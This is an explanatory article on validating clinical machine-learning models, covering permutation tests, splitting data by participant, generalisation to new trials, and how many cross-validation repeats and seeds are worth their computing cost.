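The permutation test works only if the shuffled runs include every step that used the diagnoses. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) measured what happens when they leave out the search for the best pipeline, using simulated studies of 40 people with no real effect. One version of the test reran only the winning pipeline on the shuffled diagnoses, as if the researchers had chosen it in advance. The other repeated the search across all the pipelines after every shuffle. Both should give a false positive 5% of the time.

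| Pipelines searched | False positives, winner only | False positives, search repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 8 | 24% | 4% |

When Alve reran only the best of the eight pipelines, 5% of the shuffled runs reached an AUC of 0.667. When each run included the search, 5% reached 0.719. An AUC of 0.70 would therefore look significant only if the shuffled runs left out the search.

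The percentages are rough because Alve simulated only 25 to 30 studies for each row. The 24% matches six studies out of 25, which gives a 95% interval of about 9–45%, and the 4% matches one. Some of the difference may also come from a distorted AUC. Alve's search ran inside the training folds, so its score on shuffled diagnoses should average 0.5, but it averaged 0.56. Alve could not rule out that pooling scores from different types of model had distorted the AUC. Even if it had, the full test remains valid because the distortion would affect the real and shuffled runs alike.

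Small shortcuts can also bias the test. Alve at first kept the original folds when shuffling the diagnoses in a real dataset, and the shuffled runs averaged 0.471. Those folds had been stratified by the real diagnoses. Drawing new folds after each shuffle brought the average closer to 0.5.

### Counting records instead of patients

Wearable sensors and repeated tests can produce thousands of records from a few dozen people. Alve cites a review of 65 smartphone studies with a median of 52 participants. Records from one person resemble each other, so they contain much less information than the same number of records from different people.

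Alve simulated this with 20, 40 or 80 people, each with 8 to 30 windows (stretches of sensor data). Differences between people made up 74% of the variance in each measurement. Every analysis kept each person's windows together, so nobody was in both the training and the test group, and the analyses differed only in their significance test. The table gives the share of simulated studies with a significant result when there was no real effect.

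| Significance test | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every window as independent | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| Bootstrap of windows | 68% | 77% | 80% |
| Bootstrap of people | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Permutation of people's diagnoses | 10% | 3% | 2.5% |

A standard formula explains most of the error. If a share $\rho$ of the variance lies between people, $m$ windows from one person contain as much information as

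$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent windows. For 19 windows, the average in this simulation, that is about 1.3. A test that counts all 19 has a standard error 3.8 times too small, and so should give a false positive about 60% of the time. Recruiting more people does not help, because the factor of 3.8 stays the same. Recording more windows per person makes it worse.

The average AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.53, so it did not show the problem. Resampling people instead of windows removed most but not all of the error. Alve explains that a bootstrap interval around a cross-validated score leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the models.

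The permutation test missed slightly more real effects than the bootstrap of people. When Alve added a fairly strong effect to studies of 80 people, the permutation test detected it in 93% of them and the bootstrap in 95%. With 20 people, the figures were 25% and 38%. Each percentage comes from 40 to 60 simulated studies. The permutation test's false-positive rate of 10% with 20 people has a 95% interval of 3% to 24%, which is compatible with the 5% that the theory guarantees.

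### Two cohorts and their split seeds

Alve then analysed two public datasets. One contains wrist-activity recordings from people with depression and healthy controls. The other contains smartphone data from students, some of whom scored high on a depression questionnaire. Alve chose one pipeline for both datasets in advance, and later repeated the cross-validation with new split seeds.

| | Wrist activity | Smartphones |
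|---|---|---|
| People (with depression or a high score) | 55 (23) | 38 (7) |
| Windows | 788 | 1,938 |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.928 (0.851–0.980) | 0.636 (0.388–0.858) |
| Permutation p-value | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Cases detected | 17 of 23 | 1 of 7 |
| Split seeds tried | 23 | 6 |
| Median AUC over those seeds | 0.909 | 0.712 |
| Highest minus lowest AUC | 0.095 | 0.194 |

The smartphone data had more than twice as many windows but gave a much less certain result, because only seven students had high scores.

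Alve's description of the smartphone spread as roughly twice as wide understates the difference, because a range tends to grow with the number of seeds. If the scores are normally distributed, the two ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.025 and 0.077, a threefold difference, although six seeds are too few for a precise figure.

The smartphone p-value also depends on the split. The original AUC of 0.636 was near the bottom of the sweep's range of about 0.62 to 0.82. An AUC of 0.82 would have been more than two standard deviations above the average of the shuffled runs, so another split seed might have made the result significant. Repetition can solve this problem if researchers average over the same number of splits in the real analysis and after every shuffle.

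Repeating the splits cannot show why the wrist-activity model works. Five of the 23 people with depression were in hospital, where ward routine could have changed their activity. Alve excluded them and repeated the test, which gave an AUC of 0.927 and a p-value of 0.009. People with depression had also worn the device for fewer days, an average of 17.1 compared with 22.7 in the comparison group. Matching on recording length lowered the AUC to 0.890, but Alve had not completed a permutation test for that comparison.

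### Splitting by person

Counting each data window as a separate person makes a score look too precise. If researchers also split the data by record rather than by person, the score becomes too high, because the model can identify people whose data it was trained on.

*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger, 2026) tested models meant to detect fear of another injury from the way people moved. The data came from 72 people who had had knee-ligament surgery, half of whom had this fear. Each person did between five and ten sideways hops, 623 in total. The paper compared ordinary tenfold cross-validation, which spread each person's hops over training and test groups, with leaving out one person at a time.

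| Model | Accuracy, split by hop | Accuracy, one person left out |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The k-nearest neighbours method classifies a hop by looking up the most similar hops in the training data. When the split ignores who made each hop, the most similar hops are often by the same person and have the same label. Extra trees, a relative of the random forest, can also memorise individuals. Logistic regression is less flexible and gained much less from such a split.

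Splitting by hop would also mislead a researcher choosing a model. Extra trees scored 21 points higher than logistic regression under that split, but only two points higher when the test person was new. Accuracy varied so much between people that each average in the last column has a standard error of about four points. Repeating the split by hop would make the 0.91 estimate more stable but no closer to 0.66.

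Even 0.66 may be too high. Karbalaie and colleagues kept ten of 624 features, apparently after ranking them on all participants' hops before cross-validation. If the ranking used the labels of people who later served as test cases, the list already contained information about those people. Fixing the list beforehand would then not rule out selection bias, as Karbalaie and colleagues argue it does.

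The 400-trial method of Vos and colleagues avoids the problem because it leaves out all of a person's data at once. Researchers who use k-fold cross-validation or random splits can get the same protection by keeping all of a person's records in the same part of the data.

### A new population

Even a study that splits its data by person trains and tests its model on people from the same place, recruited in the same way. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) examined how well models carry over from one clinical trial to another. It used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients in all. One trial enrolled teenagers, one older adults, one adults with a first episode, and two adults with chronic illness. The models used up to 217 variables, measured before treatment, to predict whether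 a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so chance performance is 0.5. The model was an elastic net, a penalised regression.

| Test patients | Average | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Same trial, ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
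| A different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues' models had an accuracy of 0.72 on their own training patients, 0.60 in cross-validation and 0.54 on patients from another trial. The paper's abstract contrasts the first figure with the last, as high accuracy within a trial and chance performance outside it. Two-thirds of that fall is ordinary overfitting, which cross-validation already reveals. The remaining 0.06 appears only with patients from another trial, and part of it may be selection bias, because the team chose the best of 400 combinations of settings and reported its score on the same folds used to choose it.

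Vos and colleagues reran part of this analysis with new seeds, using random forests. Their averages hardly moved:

| | Original | New seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the training patients | 0.737 | 0.735 |
| Tested on a trial left out | 0.537 | 0.539 |

With new seeds, each average changed by 0.002, about a thirtieth of the 0.06 gap between cross-validation and a new trial. Results for some single trials changed more, especially one of the chronic-illness trials and the trial of older adults, which had only 99 patients. Vos and colleagues see these changes as evidence that the study was hard to reproduce, and as a reason to seek a method that improves both reproducibility and generalisation to new patients. Averaging over seeds would make the results for single trials more stable, but the average on unseen trials would stay at about 0.54, because the new seeds barely changed it.

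### Different patients or too many variables?

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the models failed on new trials because the patients or the trials' procedures differed too much, or because the trials did not measure the right things. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation: 217 variables were too many for the number of patients.

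They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials of two related antipsychotics, including the five above, and drew training and test groups at random from the pool, so the groups did not differ systematically by trial. With 33 variables, mostly symptom ratings, the average balanced accuracy was 0.58 for an elastic net and 0.61 for a random forest. When they added simulated, uninformative variables to match the numbers of variables in the original study, the averages fell to 0.54 and 0.53. A score of 0.54 can therefore be explained without differences between trials.

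Having too many variables doesn't easily explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.54, though. The models that Chekroud and colleagues cross-validated within single trials used the same variables and had far fewer patients to learn from, so they should have done worse than the models trained on four trials. Either choosing among 400 settings inflated the 0.60, or patients are easier to predict from others in the same trial than from patients in other trials.

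Hieronymus and colleagues also showed that models can work on new trials. They combined five algorithms, trained them on 4,384 patients with the 33 variables, and tested them on three trials not used for training or tuning. Balanced accuracy was 0.68. Their result of 0.63 on the pooled trials is weaker evidence, because they had picked the 33 variables partly from earlier analyses and tuned the models on the pooled data. They still consider the predictions far from clinically useful. All the trials tested drugs from one family.

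*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reports a similar result from two different groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Models that predicted remission after three months had a balanced accuracy of 62–69% in cross-validation and 64–66% in the group they were not trained on.

A model's performance in a new population can therefore be near chance or almost unchanged, and researchers cannot predict which from repeated splits of one dataset. They need to test the model on patients from another population. If they have no such patients, they can only report that nobody has tested the model elsewhere.

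### What to fix in advance and report

Researchers can prevent much of the selection described above by writing down their analysis plan before they see any results. The plan should name the candidate pipelines, the main score, the method for splitting the data, the random seeds and the number of repeats. If the number of repeats is not fixed in advance, a researcher can stop when the average looks good.

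The report should then let readers separate the different kinds of uncertainty. The figures in this example are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Which randomness changed | New split and new training seed in every repeat |
| Seeds | 1 to 100, each fixing both the split and the training |
| Number of repeats | 100, as planned |
| Distribution of scores | Mean AUC 0.80, standard deviation 0.01 between repeats, all 100 scores in a supplement |
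| Interval that counts patients | 0.74–0.86, from 258 patients |

Readers who see only the standard deviation of 0.01 could mistake it for the uncertainty about how the model will perform on new patients. The full list of scores is more useful than the lowest and highest alone, which move further apart as researchers add repeats.

Two guidelines cover studies of this kind. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what authors should report about a prediction model, including how they divided the data, how they built and tuned the model, and the confidence intervals for its performance. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results. A completed checklist makes problems easier to find but does not prevent them. Karbalaie and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and supplied the checklist, and their detailed description lets a reader question how they chose the ten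 features and see that they used a single seed, 42, throughout.

Checklists and permutation tests cannot correct for choices that researchers made after seeing earlier results and did not report. Alve notes that only registering the plan in advance or testing on a new cohort can address them. Chekroud and colleagues registered their design, outcome and cross-validation method in August 2016, before they had access to the data, and filed minor updates in 2023.

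## How many repetitions to run and what they cost

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of repeats, $R$, but the standard deviation of the remaining split noise falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$. Halving the noise takes four times as many repeats, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

### The square-root rule on heart-scan data

Singh and colleagues ran single and ten-repeat versions of tenfold cross-validation, each with 100 split seeds, so we can test this rule on their results. Ten repeats should divide the range of the 100 AUCs by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

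| Dataset and model | Range, one run | Expected range, ten repeats | Measured range, ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 681 patients, logistic regression | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 681 patients, naive Bayes | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 681 patients, linear discriminant analysis | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 681 patients, random forest | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 2,691 patients, logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
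| 2,691 patients, naive Bayes | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 2,691 patients, linear discriminant analysis | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2,691 patients, random forest | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The one clear exception, naive Bayes on the larger dataset, may be a misprint. The lowest AUC for ten repeats appears as 0.712, but the confidence interval beside it is centred on about 0.718. If the lowest AUC is actually 0.718, the range is 0.011.

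The researchers also timed the random forest on the smaller dataset, using a 2.7 GHz Intel Core i5 processor.

| Validation | Models trained | Time | Range of AUC over 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 70/30 split | 1 | 1.6 s | 0.101 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 3.8 s | 0.021 |
| Ten repeats of tenfold | 100 | 26 s | 0.005 |
| Bootstrap, 500 samples | 500 | 125 s | 0.004 |
| Leave-one-out | 681 | 114 s | No split noise |

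Apart from leave-one-out, which was faster per model, these times fit a fixed overhead of about 1.3 seconds plus 0.25 seconds for each model. The bootstrap trained five times as many models as ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation but was barely more stable.

### When more repeats stop improving the estimate

For this random forest, as for logistic regression on the same patients, split noise has a standard deviation of about 0.004 and the choice of patients a standard error of about 0.017. Repetition therefore has little left to remove:

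| Repeats of tenfold | Approximate time | Split noise | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | 0.0040 | 0.0175 |
| 10 | 26 s | 0.0013 | 0.0170 |
| 100 | 4 min | 0.0004 | 0.0170 |
| 400 | 17 min | 0.0002 | 0.0170 |

Removing all the split noise lowers the total error by about 3%, and the first ten repeats achieve nearly all of that reduction. The figure of 0.017 is approximate, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. The reduction would be 7% if the true figure were 0.010 and about 1% if it were 0.025.

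The same arithmetic gives a rough rule for other datasets. Let $r$ be the variance that splitting adds to a single run, divided by the sampling variance. The total error comes within 1% of its minimum after about $50r$ runs. Here $r$ is about 0.055 for tenfold cross-validation, so three repeats, or 30 models, are enough. For single 70/30 splits, the split noise is about 0.020 and $r$ is 1.4, so the same precision takes about 70 splits.

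### Repeating until two teams would agree

A stricter reason to repeat is to make sure that another team with different seeds would report nearly the same number. Each team's average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{R}$, where $\sigma$ is the split noise of one run, and the difference between two averages varies $\sqrt{2}$ times as much. For 95% of pairs of teams to agree within a tolerance $\epsilon$, they need about

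$$R = \frac{7.7\,\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

runs each. The table compares the tenfold runs on the 681 heart patients ($\sigma = 0.004$) with the single 70/30 splits that An and colleagues drew from 258 meningioma patients ($\sigma = 0.045$).

| Tolerance for AUC | Tenfold runs, heart data | Single splits, meningioma data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 160 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 620 |
| 0.001 | 120 | 16,000 |

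Hundreds of repeats make sense for single splits of a small dataset, but rarely for full runs of cross-validation. In either case, running enough repeats for the results to agree to three decimal places is not worth the extra computation, because sampling variance already makes the second decimal uncertain.

Researchers seldom know $\sigma$ before they start, but they can set the tolerance in advance, estimate $\sigma$ from the first ten or twenty runs, and continue until $R$ is large enough to meet the tolerance. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) develops a sequential method of this kind for results that depend on random splits. The decision to stop should depend only on the spread of the scores, not on their average.

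The paper also points out that searching for a lucky seed takes much more computation when results are averaged this way. On the meningioma data, the best of 20 single splits would on average be 0.08 above the mean AUC. The best of 20 averages, each over 160 splits, would be only 0.007 above it, and finding it would take 3,200 training runs. If the median of the runs differs materially from the mean, the paper recommends finding out why some splits give extreme results, for example by checking the data for outliers.

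### Why some models gain more from extra splits

The benefit of extra random splits depends on how strongly errors correlate across splits. If the correlation is 0.2 for 80/20 splits, as Nadeau and Bengio assume, five splits bring the variance of the average error within a factor of two of its minimum, and more splits seem to add little. Eve and colleagues found that this can be too pessimistic. They measured the *sample gain*, how many times larger a single test set must be to match the precision of the average. In simulations with 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, a stable linear method, and 15 for random features, which fits a linear model to randomly generated transformations of the inputs. On real data, including tissue images and language tasks, it reached about 11 after 20 splits.

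After 20 splits, a correlation of 0.2 gives a gain of 4.2, while a correlation of 0.05 gives 10.3. The correlation is probably lower for models that change a lot when retrained. Such a model may classify a borderline patient correctly after one split and wrongly after the next, so the average over many models is a steadier measure of how hard that patient is to classify than one model's result.

Eve and colleagues use the first few splits to estimate how much the splits repeat one another, which they call redundancy, and stop early if more splits would bring little gain. This helps when a model is slow to train. However, the sample gain covers only the noise from testing on a limited number of people, not how much the models would improve or worsen with other training patients. It is also measured against a single split, so it does not conflict with the 3% above, which is measured against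 a tenfold run that already tests everyone.

### A guarantee for predictions

The square-root rule describes average behaviour, while Williams and Schuler give a guarantee. They call an algorithm $(\epsilon,\delta)$-seed-stable if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, two training runs on the same data with different seeds give predictions for the same person that differ by less than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, at least 90% of pairs of runs must give a person predicted risks less than ten percentage points apart.

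Any algorithm can meet this standard if researchers average enough models. In the procedure that Williams and Schuler studied, called subbagging, each model trains on a random subset of the people and has its own seed. For $k$ people, it is enough to average

$$V \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\left(4v^2+\frac{2\epsilon}{3}\right)$$

models, where $v^2$ is the variance of a single model's prediction across subsets and seeds. For predictions between 0 and 1, $v^2$ can't exceed 1/4, which happens when half the models predict 0 and the other half predict 1. In that worst case, with one person and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the formula gives

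$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.01}\left(1+0.067\right) = 299.6 \times 1.067 = 319.5,$$

so 320 models are enough. Other requirements change the number greatly:

| People | Tolerance $\epsilon$ | SD of one model's prediction | Models needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 (worst case) | 320 |
| 48 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 733 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1,239 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 30,158 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 32 |

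Covering all 48 people in the Alzheimer's dataset only about doubles the number of models needed, but a tolerance of one percentage point multiplies it by almost a hundred. The formula also gives a higher number than necessary if the averages follow a bell curve. In that case, about 136 models would be enough in the worst case and six in the last row.

Williams and Schuler tested the figure of 320 on a small neural network, using one simulated dataset of 100 people and 1,000 seeds. When each prediction came from a single network, 75% of pairs of seeds gave predictions more than ten points apart for the same test person, but no pair did when each prediction was the average of 320 networks.

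### Stopping when the result is stable

The worst-case formula often demands far more models than necessary, so Williams and Schuler also designed a rule that stops as soon as a result is stable. Their example is the effect of a treatment on the risk of an outcome, calculated with models that predict who receives the treatment and who has the outcome. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a failure probability of 1%, it works like this:

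1. Draw random halves of the people and train the models on each half with a new seed. Continue until every person has been outside the training half a minimum number of times.
2. Average each person's predictions over the models that did not train on that person, and calculate the treatment effect from these averages.
3. Use the spread between the models to estimate how far a complete rerun would be from this result.
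4. Stop if a 99% interval for that difference lies within one percentage point of zero. Otherwise, train more models, keep the old ones, and return to step 2.

In a simulation with 100 people, the rule typically stopped after about 396 halves and took 20 seconds. About 1.04% of pairs of seeds gave effects more than a point apart, close to the 1% target. The table shows the same share for ordinary cross-validation, first with one seed and then with the final estimates averaged over 80 seeds.

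| Division of the people | One seed | Average over 80 seeds | Time for 80 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts | 90.5% | 90.4% | 11 s |
| Ten parts | 79.1% | 78.3% | 1 min |
| Leave-one-out | 31.5% | 0% | 10 min |

The run times again scale with the number of models. With 80 seeds, the models are trained on 160, 800 and 8,000 groups respectively, which takes about 0.07 seconds per group.

Surprisingly, averaging over 80 seeds barely helped in the first two rows. If each of the 80 runs had divided the people anew, the spread between averages would have fallen by a factor of nine and, assuming a bell curve, the shares would have dropped to about 29% and 2%. The 80 runs in each average probably used the same division and changed only the training seed, so the noise from the split remained. Leave-one-out has no split noise, which would explain why averaging worked there.

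If that is right, the comparison understates how well plain averaging can perform. About 95 tenfold runs, each with a new division of the data, would have met the target in just over a minute. The adaptive rule would still be three or four times faster, and with it researchers would not have to guess the number of runs.

Following the rule for the number of repetitions removes only the randomness that the seeds add to the analysis, and the uncertainty from the small sample remains. In a trial with 50 treated and 50 untreated people, 20% of whom have the outcome, the estimated effect has a standard error of eight percentage points, no matter how closely the results from different seeds agree.

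### The running times of the 400-trial method

Vos and colleagues report that their method was much faster than leave-one-subject-out validation on most datasets. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, which trains up to 400 forests for each person left out instead of one. On the breast cancer data, leave-one-subject-out validation took 15 minutes for 683 people. Repeating it 400 times should take 100 hours, but they report 7.2 minutes.

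The time for a single 80/20 split provides another check, because that design trains one forest. The table compares the reported times with those expected for 400 forests in total and for 400 forests per record.

| Dataset | Records | Reported time | 400 forests in total | 400 forests per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 32 | 0.07 min | 0.07 min | 2.1 min |
| Alzheimer's disease | 48 | 6.1 min | 0.13 min | 6.4 min |
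| Glaucoma | 196 | 1.2 min | 1.3 min | 4.4 hours |
| Glass | 214 | 0.6 min | 0.7 min | 2.4 hours |
| Diamonds | 250 | 2 min | 2 min | 8.3 hours |
| "Diabetes" | 351 | 1.6 min | 1.3 min | 7.8 hours |
| Diamonds | 500 | 4 min | 4 min | 33 hours |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 7.2 min | 0.7 min | 7.6 hours |
| Colleges | 777 | 2.4 min | 4 min | 52 hours |
| Diamonds | 2,000 | 16 min | 20 min | 28 days |
| Diamonds | 5,000 | 38.4 min | 47 min | 162 days |

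Nine of the 11 times are close to the time needed to train 400 forests in total. The Alzheimer's time matches 400 forests for each of the 48 people, and the breast cancer time matches neither. Running forests in parallel could not explain the gap, since the breast cancer run would have to be at least 60 times faster and the larger of the two types of computer that Vos and colleagues used had ten cores.

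The nine times might each cover only one person's 400 trials. That would make the method far slower than the article suggests but wouldn't affect the rankings. The program might instead have run only 400 trials for the whole dataset, and the rankings would then be based on much less repetition than the article describes. It might also have stopped early for most people, since the method allows "up to" 400 trials. The published R code should show which explanation is right, so readers should check it before relying on the times or concluding that the rankings are wrong.

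Only the Alzheimer's row fits the described method, which took about 44 times as long there as leave-one-subject-out validation (6.1 minutes against 0.14). Six minutes is still a short time for a dataset of 48 people. For several hundred people, the method would take hours or days, and researchers can remove the same seed noise more simply by adding trees to each forest.

### When each model takes hours to train

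Deep networks allow far fewer repetitions because each training run takes so much computation. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-aware geometric Mamba network for breast tumor segmentation in 3D MRI*, trained a network to outline breast tumours in scans of 161 patients. They scored it with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true tumour regions, divided by the sum of the two volumes, so a perfect outline scores 100%. They used 80% of the patients for training and 10%, about 16 patients, for testing, and ran 200 passes through the training data on one graphics card.

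One study compared nine methods on a single split, then retrained its own network on five new random splits. The Dice score averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The original split had given 70.3%, so it had not inflated the score. On a second dataset of 100 patients, the average was 79.2% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

Five splits are enough to show that the result varies, but not to measure the variation well. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.3 from five results is compatible with a true value from 1.4 to 6.6. On the original split, the new network beat the next-best method by 0.99 points, but Kuang and colleagues did not repeat the other methods on the five splits. Testing both networks on the same patients cancels some of the noise, so the lead may be more stable than the scores themselves. Retraining the second-best network on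 the same five splits would have shown whether the lead held up, and would have taken five more training runs.

If one training run takes 12 hours, five splits take two and a half days. Ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation take 50 days, compared with 26 seconds for the random forest on the heart data. At that rate of 12 hours per run, training 400 networks for each of the 161 patients would take 88 years.

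### Spending a fixed number of training runs

When researchers can do only a few runs, five-fold cross-validation is better than five random splits because it tests the model on every patient. Five random test groups of 16 include only about 66 of the 161 patients with breast scans.

Researchers who can do more training runs can add folds or repeats. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* shows that, under certain conditions on the model, the best use of a fixed number of training runs is a single round of cross-validation with as many folds as possible. AUC is an exception when researchers calculate it within each fold. With 14 folds of the Alzheimer's dataset, each containing one patient, they would compare only 34 of the 476 patient-control pairs. A variant called paired k-fold avoids this by testing every pair.

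Researchers should also change the split before they try several training seeds on the same split. Eve and colleagues name data splitting as the largest source of variation in benchmark results, ahead of random starting weights and the order of the training data. Even if the two sources were equally large, a new split for every run would be the better choice. With $S$ independent splits and $T$ training seeds on each, the variance left after averaging is

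$$\frac{V_{\text{split}}}{S}+\frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{ST}.$$

The first term shrinks with every new split, whereas the second depends only on the total number of runs, $ST$. The table gives an example with 100 runs, split noise of 0.040 and seed noise of 0.010.

| Splits | Training seeds per split | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.040 |

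Using a new training seed with each new split takes no extra computation, since every run trains a model anyway. Running several seeds on the same split measures how much of the variation comes from training alone. Two or three seeds on each of a handful of splits usually give a rough estimate.

### Software for repeated splits

Several packages automate this work. The optRF package, described in *Optimising random forest for prediction based decision-making processes*, chooses the number of trees in a forest. Barberis, Aerts and Buffa (2024) present RENOIR, a broader R tool designed for repeated random splits, in *Robustness and reproducibility for AI learning in biomedical sciences*. RENOIR draws many splits at each of several training sizes and tunes the model within each training group. It can also select features by their link to the outcome, which it does after the split so that the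 test patients do not influence the choice. It then produces an interactive report with the score of every run.

Repeats at several training sizes, unlike repeats at a single size, show whether a model is still improving as it gets more data, but they also multiply the computing time. With five sizes, 20 splits at each and tenfold cross-validation to choose among 20 settings, RENOIR would train 20,100 models, which would take about 84 minutes at 0.25 seconds each.

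RENOIR combines feature importance across all runs and gives more weight to models with better scores. This is a less strict version of the filter in the 400-trial method.

RENOIR automatically reports a 95% confidence interval based on the uncorrected standard error for random splits, so the interval becomes too narrow as splits are added. It also automatically picks an "overall best model" by choosing a training size and then taking the model with the best score at that size, which favours models that were tested on easy groups. In one demonstration, Barberis and colleagues used the same 683 breast cancer samples as Vos and colleagues, and the largest training size left only two samples for testing, so many models could score perfectly.

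A model chosen this way can still be good, but its winning score is not a fair estimate of its performance. In an earlier project with RENOIR, a model that used three DNA markers to detect a mutation in kidney cancer was 89% accurate in the original data and 87% accurate in a separate group of patients. The 87% figure is more trustworthy because those patients' data were not used to choose the model.
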